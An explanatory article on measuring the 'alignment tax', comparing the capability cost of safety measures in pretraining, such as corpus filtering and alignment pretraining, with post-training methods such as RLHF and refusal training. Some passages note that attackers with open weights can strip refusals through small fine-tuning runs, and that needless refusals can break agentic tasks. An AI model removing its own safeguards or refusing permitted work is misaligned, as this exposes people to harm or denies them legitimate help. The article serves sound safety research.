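# The capability cost of safety in pretraining compared with post-training

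## What an alignment tax is and when in training it is paid

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make an AI model safer. This may be ability the model would otherwise have had, or computing power, money or time. Some authors call it a safety tax. The term goes back at least to August 2019, when the computer scientist Paul Christiano used it in a talk on AI alignment, the field of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to Wiktionary, that talk is the first recorded use, and Christiano attributed the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer.

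Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages, and they can act on safety at each one. The alignment tax can therefore arise in pretraining, when a developer changes the text from which the model learns most of what it knows, or in post-training, when a developer retrains a model that already has that knowledge. The usual formula for the tax counts only the capability lost in post-training.

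### How developers build a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer takes a network with random weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) and trains it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge corpus of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. For example, the largest of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, according to their technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). Pretraining takes most of the compute, so the K2 team used small experiments to settle the learning rate and the mixture of data beforehand. A developer who wants to act on safety at this stage can use data-level interventions: removing documents about a dangerous subject, adding documents in which AI systems behave well, or rewriting or labelling harmful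 text.

Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase that follows pretraining and precedes post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. The K2 team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for midtraining, while *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives 100 billion, after 5.9 trillion in pretraining. The safety options are the same as in pretraining, but the smaller corpus is easier for a developer to run through again.

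Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to people's choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, where a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The order varies. Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, whereas the K2 team trained five specialist copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them, and finished with SFT.

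In post-training, developers teach safety through examples and rewards. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) followed an open recipe in which 150,000 of 2.15 million example conversations and 26,000 of 270,000 preference pairs concerned safety. In reinforcement learning, developers can reward safe conduct directly. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores responses to harmful prompts on four criteria: whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful safe advice. Another late option is unlearning, which is further training intended to erase knowledge the model has acquired.

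Deployment safeguards are separate from the model's weights. The most common are classifiers that check what users send in and what the model sends back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that these safeguards are available to developers who keep the weights private and sell access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

The stages of training use very different amounts of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours used in each stage of training Olmo 3, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The table below shows the GPU-hours for the final training runs of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

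| Stage | GPU-hours | Share | What a developer can change for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 86% | Documents in the main corpus |
| Midtraining, with long-context training | 52,555 | 4% | Documents in a smaller, curated corpus |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18,070 | 1.5% | Example answers, including refusals |
| Preference training (DPO) | 661 | under 0.1% | Which of two answers counts as better |
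| Reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 8% | What the scorer rewards |

When Morrison and colleagues count experiments and failed runs as well as final runs, pretraining falls to 49% of the GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family, because trials took up more than 91% of the hours in every post-training stage. Developers expect to run post-training many times before they are satisfied, but they run pretraining at full scale about once per model.

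### The usual formula and what it leaves out

LessWrong's *alignment tax* page defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. This definition includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance, and does not specify a stage of training. Experimenters need a narrower measure that they can calculate. An early attempt, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), ran the same tests on models with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On coding, the larger models did better with the prompt, so the tax can be negative.

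By 2026 the comparison had a formula. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

Here θ_pre stands for the weights of the pretrained model, θ_safe for the weights after one or more rounds of safety training, and Φ for the score on D_eval, a set of general tests. If the pretrained model scores 60 and the safety-trained model scores 57, the tax is three points.

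This works for post-training because anyone who has the pretrained model can test it. It fails for pretraining, since any ability that a data-level intervention removes is already missing from θ_pre. This lowers both terms of the formula, so the subtraction cancels it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second developer removes part of the corpus before training, and the pretrained model scores 56 instead of 60. The model then needs only light safety training and ends at 55.5. The formula gives this developer a tax of 0.5 points, compared with 3 points for the developer who kept the full corpus, even though the second developer's model is weaker.

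In practice, the measurement often starts even later. Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through their makers' own post-training, and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two models as its baseline. Such papers report the capability lost in one more round of training, which excludes any lost in the makers' post-training. The *SAVeR²* definition also uses the model before safety training as its baseline. It sets the tax to zero whenever reasoning has improved, so it cannot register a gain.

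The remedy is to compare with a model that does not exist yet: the one the same developer would have built, on the same budget, without the safety measure. Write Φ(d, p) for the final score of a model with pretraining data d and post-training p, where 0 marks the ordinary version of each and s the version with a safety measure. Then

- the tax on an early measure is Φ(0, 0) − Φ(s, 0);
- the tax on a late measure is Φ(0, 0) − Φ(0, s);
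- the tax on using both is Φ(0, 0) − Φ(s, s).

All three are comparable because they start from the same untreated model. The third need not equal the sum of the other two, since an early measure may make later safety training easier or harder. In the invented example, the second developer used both an early measure and later safety training. If we assume for simplicity that the untreated model gets no post-training, the tax is 60 − 55.5 = 4.5 points. A real comparison should give the untreated model ordinary post-training, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and the gains from that can hide the losses from safety training.

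To measure an early tax, Tice and colleagues pretrained one model on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus plus about 1% of synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems, then put both through identical post-training. Across seven general tests, the first model averaged 0.49 and the second 0.45. Because the shared post-training already contained safety data, this four-point gap is Φ(0, s) − Φ(s, s), the capability lost by adding the early measure to a model that already has the late one. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, too much for the team to repeat the runs, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the gap. The before-and-after formula remains popular because it avoids the compute needed for a second pretraining run.

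A counterfactual comparison can also disagree with a before-and-after comparison within post-training. Besides its main definition of the tax, *SAVeR²* gives one for a single training step. The method trains on safety data and reasoning data together, and the baseline is the step the model would have taken on the reasoning data alone. For small steps the tax is approximately −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩, where η is the learning rate and g_s and g_r are the gradients of the safety and reasoning objectives, which determine how each objective would move the weights. When the two gradients conflict, their inner product is negative and the tax is positive. The model may well get better at reasoning during such a step and still incur a tax, because it would have improved more without the safety data.

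### Lost performance, development effort and delay

Lower test scores are only one form of alignment tax. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds in a blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is any loss of ability in the aligned model compared with the unaligned one. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, compute, and pay for the people who supply feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before release. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier made a similar distinction between systems that compete on performance, on cost and on date.

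Leike gave rough figures for two of them. Developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used model trained with RLHF, cost perhaps 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it, and most of that cost did not depend on model size. The post-training pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three by the time Leike was writing, because the team could reuse data and code. These are one insider's estimates for models that are now several generations old. They are useful here mainly for showing that the forms of the tax can change independently, so a team can shorten the delay without changing the performance tax.

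Leike's definitions have the same limitation as the formula. His performance tax compares the aligned model with an unaligned pretrained one, and he measures delay from the pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one. If a developer delays pretraining to build and check a filter, this measure leaves out the lost time. Counting it requires measuring the time to reach each model from the day the developer would otherwise have begun pretraining.

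### Removing knowledge and shaping dispositions

The word "safer" covers two aims that call for different tests. Some measures are meant to keep a model ignorant of dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dual-use biology (knowledge that can serve both legitimate research and serious harm) before training their models, then tested them with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. A lower score means the measure worked better. Other measures are meant to shape what a model tends to do without removing knowledge. Tice and colleagues gave their models thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned course of action, and counted how often the models chose the misaligned one.

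Developers can pursue both aims during pretraining or afterwards. To limit a model's knowledge, they can filter the corpus or attempt unlearning later. To shape its dispositions, they can add text about well-behaved AI systems to the corpus, which is called alignment pretraining, or rely on refusal training and RLHF later. Developers can also use filtering to try to change dispositions, as Tice and colleagues did when they trained a model on a corpus from which they had removed most discussion of AI.

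Success at one aim gives little assurance about the other. Refusal training leaves the underlying capabilities in the weights, and *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals with a small fine-tuning run. The paper also tested ways to delete a capability after an evaluation has flagged it. In trials on harmless stand-ins, none of the methods tested could delete the capability, resist attack and spare useful related skills all at once. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes the underlying problem as a gap between what a model does and what it could do. Filtering narrows that gap for one subject, but it does nothing to make a model honest. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

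The tax also takes different forms. Removing knowledge from a model prevents legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives the example of coding ability, which is highly valuable to customers but could also help with cyberattacks. A model trained to behave well keeps its knowledge, and its tax is more likely to show up as refusals of reasonable requests or weaker reasoning. Comparing the capability lost to a biology filter with that lost to RLHF therefore can't show which method is better unless both have first reached the same result on the same safety test.

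According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to reduce it. For a developer choosing when to act, this depends on whether a given amount of safety carries a smaller tax in pretraining or in post-training. The other is to get developers to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination. That is harder to arrange among rivals, and it is unclear whether competing companies would accept a tax at pretraining, when they have to commit before the most expensive run begins.

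## How to measure both taxes in the same units

A developer choosing between safety interventions in pretraining and post-training has to measure both taxes in the same units. A sound comparison holds safety fixed, measures each capability loss against an untreated control, and expresses that loss as compute, which the developer can then convert to time.

### The measuring procedure

1. Fix the safety target. Before training anything, the developer chooses a safety test, the result the model must reach and the attacks it must withstand. One possible target is that no more than 5% of requests for weapons advice get a usable answer, even after an attacker has fine-tuned the model.
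2. Train an untreated control. It has the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), compute and ordinary post-training as the treated model, and lacks only the safety measure.
3. Compare at matched safety. The developer runs each measure at several strengths and compares costs only at settings that reach the target.
4. Score several capability areas separately, including the harmless subjects closest to the dangerous one.
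5. Repeat the runs with different random seeds, to learn how much scores vary by chance.

Choosing a control is harder when the safety measure removes data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic experiment, compared pairs of models, one pretrained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The filtered corpus came from a larger initial pool, so both models saw the same number of examples. A developer who already uses all the good text available can't replace the text that filtering removes, so they should also train a model on the smaller filtered corpus. Otherwise, the measured tax will leave out the capability lost by having less text.

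The control for a late measure should go through as many post-training steps as the treated model, with ordinary examples in place of the safety ones. Sun and colleagues name optimiser settings and data curation among the possible causes of a drop after safety training. If the control shares those settings, their effect cancels out in the comparison.

Matched safety matters because most measures have a dial. A filter can remove more or fewer documents, and safety training can run for longer or shorter. Suppose a developer tests an early and a late measure at three strengths each, with these invented results:

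| Harmful requests the model answers | Points lost with the early measure | Points lost with the late measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 3.0 |

If one team tests only the weakest late setting and another tests only the strongest early setting, the late measure appears to have a third of the early measure's tax. When both meet a target of 5%, the late measure's tax is twice as large. The ranking can change with the target, so a tax means little without its safety level. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used this kind of sweep to compare two filters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens and comparing the damage to biology at equal damage to medicine, the subject it aimed to remove. If a measure can't reach the target at any setting, its tax at that target is undefined.

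Chance variation limits how small a tax an experiment can detect. If identical runs with different seeds have scores with standard deviation σ, the difference between the averages of *n* treated and *n* untreated runs has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). If σ is one point, the standard error is 1.4 points with one pair of runs and half a point with eight. Hardly anyone can afford eight pairs of full pretraining runs. Repeating small runs is cheaper, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that even the untreated models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for its question-answering tests to be informative, so it evaluated models of that size by how well they predicted text. It repeated only the refusal training, with three seeds.

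### Relative scores

A model that guesses on four-option questions gets 25% right, so a raw accuracy of 30% represents little knowledge. The relative score corrects for this:

$$\rho = \frac{a_s - c}{a_0 - c}$$

Here *a*ₛ is accuracy with the safety measure, *a*₀ is the control's accuracy, and *c* is the accuracy from guessing. A ρ of 1 means no change, and 0 means the treated model does no better than chance. The share of ability lost is 1 − ρ. On useful subjects this is the tax, and on a test of dangerous knowledge it is the safety gain.

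Chen and colleagues used this formula for multiple-choice tests. At their chosen setting, the filter lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 points. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing gives a relative score of 5.8/8.7, or 0.67, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy.

The division also magnifies noise when the control is close to chance. Both accuracies in that experiment have a margin of ±0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the relative score is uncertain by about 0.06. Had the accuracies been 27% and 26% with the same margins, the relative score would have been 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.22, which is nearly worthless. A test is therefore suitable only if the control scores well above chance.

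Chen and colleagues used perplexity for prose and code. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so the relative score becomes 2 − *P*ₛ/*P*₀, where *P*ₛ and *P*₀ are the perplexities with and without the safety measure. If perplexity rises by 2%, the score is 0.98.

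Relative scores make subjects easier to compare, but they don't measure how much compute it would take to recover the lost capability. The 2% loss in a score of 0.98 is trivial only if it takes little compute to recover.

### Effective compute

Both taxes can be measured in effective compute. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, if a new technique lets a developer reach the same capability with half the compute, each unit of compute counts double. A safety measure with a tax has the opposite effect, making each unit count for less.

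The developer first trains untreated models of several sizes and plots loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points usually lie close to a straight line, *L*₀(*C*) = *A C*⁻ᵇ, where *A* and *b* are constants fitted to the runs. The developer then takes the treated model's loss and finds the compute at which the untreated line reaches it. That is the treated model's effective compute. Dividing the compute actually spent by the effective compute gives the slowdown:

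$$k = \frac{C}{C_{\text{eff}}} = \left(\frac{L_s}{L_0}\right)^{1/b}$$

*L*ₛ and *L*₀ are the losses of the treated and untreated models at the same compute *C*. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the untreated loss by 10%, so that *b* is about 0.046, and an untreated model trained with 10²² operations reaches a loss of 2.43. With the same compute, the treated model reaches 2.45. Its perplexity is 2% higher, which gives the earlier relative score of 0.98. Yet *k* is about 1.2, because an untreated model could have reached 2.45 with only 8.4 × 10²¹ operations. These numbers are invented, but whenever extra compute improves loss slowly, offsetting a small increase in loss takes a much larger percentage increase in compute.

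*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* applied the method to medicine, where the aim was a large slowdown. The tax is the slowdown measured the same way on subjects the developer wants the model to keep.

The method has two limitations. First, *k* can depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point with a multiplier that grows from 2 to 1,000. A safety measure's slowdown could also grow or shrink with scale, so a developer should measure *k* at several sizes before extrapolating to a full run. Second, the slowdown can differ from the factor of extra compute that the treated model needs to catch up. Measuring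 that factor requires the treated model's own curve, and the two factors are equal only if the treated and untreated models' curves are parallel.

The other problem is that pretraining loss cannot measure any effect of post-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a common measure of progress across developers. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The omission is large, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Loss also changes with the tokenizer and the data (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), so even for an early measure the treated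 model and its control must share both.

To price a post-training tax in compute, a developer can replace loss with a score built from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model of capability *M* scores σ(α(*M* − *D*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where σ here is the S-shaped logistic function and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Within a family of models built by the same recipe, they found that *M* rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, by about 0.168 for each unit of natural logarithm. A loss of Δ*M* therefore converts to

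$$k = e^{\Delta M/0.168}$$

If safety training lowers *M* by 0.05, recovering the lost capability would take about 35% more pretraining compute. On a benchmark with α = 1, a score of 50% would fall to 48.75%. The conversion is rough because 0.168 is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models. The values for the individual families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the extra compute between 28% and 52%. The conversion also treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Even so, it puts a refusal-trained model and a filtered one on the same scale, which is not possible using loss.

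Leike suggested another unit in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the extra compute a model needs at inference, when it is answering users, to regain the lost performance. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% when a tenth of tasks need the best of four answers. That figure is right if the model writes the four answers in addition to a first attempt; if the first attempt is one of the four, the tax is 30%. A developer pays for the extra inference compute with every use, but pays for pretraining compute only once. For a model that costs $100 million to train and $300 million to run over its lifetime, a 10% tax costs $10 million in training or $30 million at inference.

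### The total for a whole pipeline

Few developers would use a pretraining safety measure alone. Most would add some safety post-training, and the pretraining measure may change how much of it they need. The right comparison is therefore between two complete pipelines that reach the same safety target.

As before, Φ(*d*, *p*) is the final score with pretraining data *d* and post-training *p*. Let *r* be whatever safety post-training a model still needs to reach the target after the early measure. Then

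$$\underbrace{\Phi(0,0)-\Phi(s,0)}_{\text{early tax}} + \underbrace{\Phi(s,0)-\Phi(s,r)}_{\text{remaining late tax}} \quad \text{against} \quad \underbrace{\Phi(0,0)-\Phi(0,s)}_{\text{late tax alone}}$$

Suppose the untreated model scores 60, and post-training alone reaches the target at a score of 56, so the late tax is 4 points. With the early measure, the model scores 59, then needs only light safety training and ends at 57. The early tax is 1 point and the remaining late tax is 2, for a total of 3. The early measure is worthwhile because it reduces the late tax by 2 points and adds an early tax of only 1. If it reduced the late tax by only half a point, the developer would do better without it.

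A safety intervention in pretraining can also make post-training harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering made refusal training easier or harder, depending on the kind of filter. To measure this effect, an experimenter must let the strength of post-training differ between the two pipelines. Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training in their work on alignment pretraining, so they could measure how much the pretraining intervention reduced capability, but not how much post-training it might have replaced.

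Taxes expressed as slowdown factors multiply. An early factor of 1.05 and a remaining late factor of 1.10 give a total of 1.155, which is less than a late factor of 1.20 alone. The early factor should include the compute for filtering the corpus or writing synthetic documents. If that work takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, it contributes a factor of 1.01.

### From compute to delay

Competing developers care about time. A developer who has lost some effective compute could wait for better algorithms to make up for it. Ho and colleagues define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and their central estimate is sixfold a year. After *t* months, the same compute does the work of 6^(*t*/12) times as much. Setting this equal to *k* and solving for *t* gives

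$$t = \frac{12 \ln k}{\ln 6} \text{ months}$$

An extra 1% of compute then equals a delay of about 2 days, 10% about 19 days, and a doubling about 4.6 months. The invented 2% rise in perplexity, which has a slowdown of 1.2, equals a delay of about five weeks. Because the formula uses logarithms, the delays from an early tax and a remaining late tax can be added together.

The conversion assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate, that the developer's compute budget stays fixed, and that new algorithms help the treated model as much as the untreated one at every scale. It also assumes that more compute can make up the loss. This is plausible if all capabilities are slightly weaker, but a model may never learn virology from a corpus that contains none, however long it trains.

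The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year, and get about 9 when they follow the models with the most efficient algorithms. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an older estimate of about 3 for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. It estimates 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training.

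| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | 1% more compute | 10% more | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Older estimate cited by MIRI | 3.3 days | 32 days | 7.6 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central | 2.0 days | 19 days | 4.6 months |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.7 days | 16 days | 3.8 months |
| 16× | MIRI, low | 1.3 days | 13 days | 3.0 months |
| 60× | MIRI, high | 0.9 days | 9 days | 2.0 months |

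Progress has probably sped up since these estimates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to. If efficiency were also improving twice as fast, every delay in the table would be halved. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. That speedup reflects both better algorithms and more compute, so it doesn't give a new rate for the formula, but it is evidence against assuming a constant rate.

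Assuming a fixed budget is also unrealistic. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If training compute grew at the same pace alongside sixfold yearly efficiency gains, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year, and a 10% tax would put a developer about 11 days behind an untaxed rival, instead of the 19 days under a fixed budget. A developer could also train for longer. Using 10% more compute would add nine days to a 90-day run, provided no other project needs the chips. The formula is best for judging whether a tax delays a developer by days, weeks or months.

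### Common measurement errors

Averages can hide a loss in one subject. Suppose a filter lowers a model's virology score from 70% to 50% and leaves nine other subjects at 70%. The average falls by only two points, to 68%, and the relative score for the whole set is 0.96. The relative score for virology alone is 0.56, a loss that would matter to a vaccine company. The average also depends on how many tests cover each subject. Ho and colleagues observe that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in their scale. The subject most at risk is usually a harmless one closely related to the dangerous one. Chen and colleagues filtered out text on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which put ordinary chemistry and biology most at risk.

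Developers who skip the untreated control tend to compare a new model with their last one. For example, a company might filter its corpus and, in the same release, remove duplicate pages and improve its learning-rate schedule. The score rises from 62 to 66, so the company concludes that filtering did not reduce capability. A control with the other two improvements but without filtering would have scored 68, so the tax is two points.

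With one run per condition, the measured tax can even have the wrong sign. If the true tax is one point and identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the treated model will score higher than the untreated one in about one comparison in four. A team that makes only one comparison may wrongly report that a safety measure improves capability. Chen and colleagues found that filtering hurt mathematics performance at some thresholds and helped it at others, which looks more like noise than an effect of the filter.

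Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake makes it fail, a safety measure that lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98% lowers the success rate on the whole task from 61% to 36%. A single-question test would show a loss of one point. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but a needless refusal halfway through can also make a task fail. Ho and colleagues found that the median benchmark explained 62% of the variation in the length of task a model can complete, while a score combining the benchmarks explained 85%. Developers who sell agents should measure the tax on complete tasks.

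Some safety tests give one stage an unfair advantage. Suppose two models each receive 100 dangerous requests. One has had refusal training, and it declines 96 and answers four correctly. The other was trained on a filtered corpus, and it attempts all 100 but gets only four right. A test that counts refusals scores them 96% and 0%, although an attacker gets four useful answers from either model. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge has the opposite bias, because the refusal-trained model still knows the material. Using loss on text as the measure can be unfair even between two kinds of filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* added multiple-choice and written-answer tests because one of its methods acts directly on the loss for the unwanted tokens, so a comparison of losses favors that method. A fairer test counts the correct, usable answers an attacker obtains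 from the model as released and, if the weights will be public, also after the attacker has fine-tuned it.

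## What it costs to remove data before pretraining

Filtering a dangerous subject out of the pretraining corpus takes little compute, and in published experiments it has barely harmed unrelated abilities. The larger drawback is that filtering also removes legitimate knowledge. Researchers who have tried filtering disagree about how much of that knowledge a developer must give up to make a model safer in practice.

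### The filtering procedure

Filtering has six steps, and each adds a cost.

1. Label a sample. The developer defines the unwanted subject, then has experts or a strong language model apply the definition to some documents. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering harmless questions on chemistry and biology and harmful ones from a test of weapons knowledge. The main cost is people's time.
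2. Train a cheap classifier. A small model learns from the sample to score how likely any text is to concern the subject. The developer then runs it over the whole corpus, which takes compute.
3. Set a threshold. The developer removes whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous text (higher recall), but more of what it catches is harmless (lower precision). Most of the capability loss comes from this choice.
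4. Remove the text. The developer deletes whole documents or hides single tokens within them. Deleting documents is simpler but discards more harmless text.
5. Replace the missing text. To keep the corpus at full size, the developer needs more text that passes the same filter.
6. Train and test. Comparing thresholds means pretraining a trial model for each one. A model with 6 billion parameters costs roughly $20,000 to train on 500 billion tokens, so a sweep of ten thresholds comes to about $200,000. The results may not hold for a much larger model.

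Scanning the corpus is cheap if the classifier is much smaller than the model in training. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining a model with *N* parameters takes about 6*N* operations per token, and a classifier with *c* parameters takes about 2*c* operations to score one. If the developer scans *g* tokens for every token kept, scanning adds this fraction to the cost of pretraining:

$$\frac{2cg}{6N} = \frac{cg}{3N}$$

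Scanning the corpus with a classifier of half a billion parameters adds 10% to the compute needed to pretrain a model with 1.8 billion parameters, but only 0.06% for a model with 300 billion. These figures assume that the filter removes about a tenth of the corpus, so that *g* is 1.1. With the same filter, a classifier as large as the model would add 37%. Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over the whole corpus, although it was their most accurate classifier.

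Small classifiers can work well. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained a 65-million-parameter model on educational web pages, and it picked out medical tokens slightly better than a general-purpose model six times its size. A developer can also reuse a classifier for several models. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's weapons filters for its open-weight model, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

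The loss from having to replace removed text is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much good text the developer has left. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that select text for quality, and its main finding is that using no filter can be best for language models. It also cites earlier work in which repeating the same data gave diminishing returns after about four passes. A developer with plenty of spare text therefore loses little by discarding a few percent of the corpus, while one who has already used all the good text must repeat what remains or train on less. This second developer's loss is likely to grow if compute budgets keep rising faster than the supply of text.

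### Anthropic's experiment with weapons data

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, did best on the synthetic examples, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94, and the team used it to scan the corpus. They also tried adding a second check, either with Sonnet or against a list of dangerous names.

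The list of names brought no consistent improvement. With Sonnet as the second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to grade the classifiers. If so, accuracy on a labelled sample doesn't reliably predict how well a filter works, and developers still need the trial pretraining runs.

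As shown earlier, filtering with the small classifier alone, at a threshold of 0.939, cut accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. The team found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics or general exam questions, including those on chemistry and biology, the subjects where accuracy fell most when the filter was too aggressive.

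Filtering at this threshold caused no detectable loss of general capability, but the safety gain was also modest. The unfiltered model got only a third of the questions right, so it had little dangerous knowledge to remove. The experiment is good evidence that light filtering can leave general capability almost intact, but it doesn't measure the loss for a model that would otherwise know weapons science well.

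### Filtering tokens within documents

Filtering whole documents removes acceptable text along with the unwanted text, and it misses unwanted text in the documents that pass. Rathi and Radford measured both errors, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in a corpus of educational web pages, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, the filter needlessly removed about 9% of the corpus. It also left a good deal of medical text in the documents that passed, since 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens.

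Filtering individual tokens avoids much of this waste. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In *loss masking*, the medical tokens stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical token. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn some medicine from them. Across filters of varying strength on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering consistently reduced biology capability less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical capability.

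The trained models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the effective-compute slowdown on medicine was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, these slowdowns correspond very loosely to nearly five years and about 23 months of progress.

The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models gave correct free-form answers to consumer health questions at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. When asked how adults get botulism, one token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

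Among the subjects the team wanted to keep, token filtering slightly lowered multiple-choice scores in biology but had no effect on scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science. Token-filtered and document-filtered models did equally well on these tests, even though token filtering removed much more medical knowledge.

However, the result depends on what Rathi and Radford counted as medicine. They included virology, immunology, pathology, neurology and human physiology, so a model that lost those subjects was a success by their measure. A company that sells models to hospitals or vaccine makers would count this as a very large loss of useful capability.

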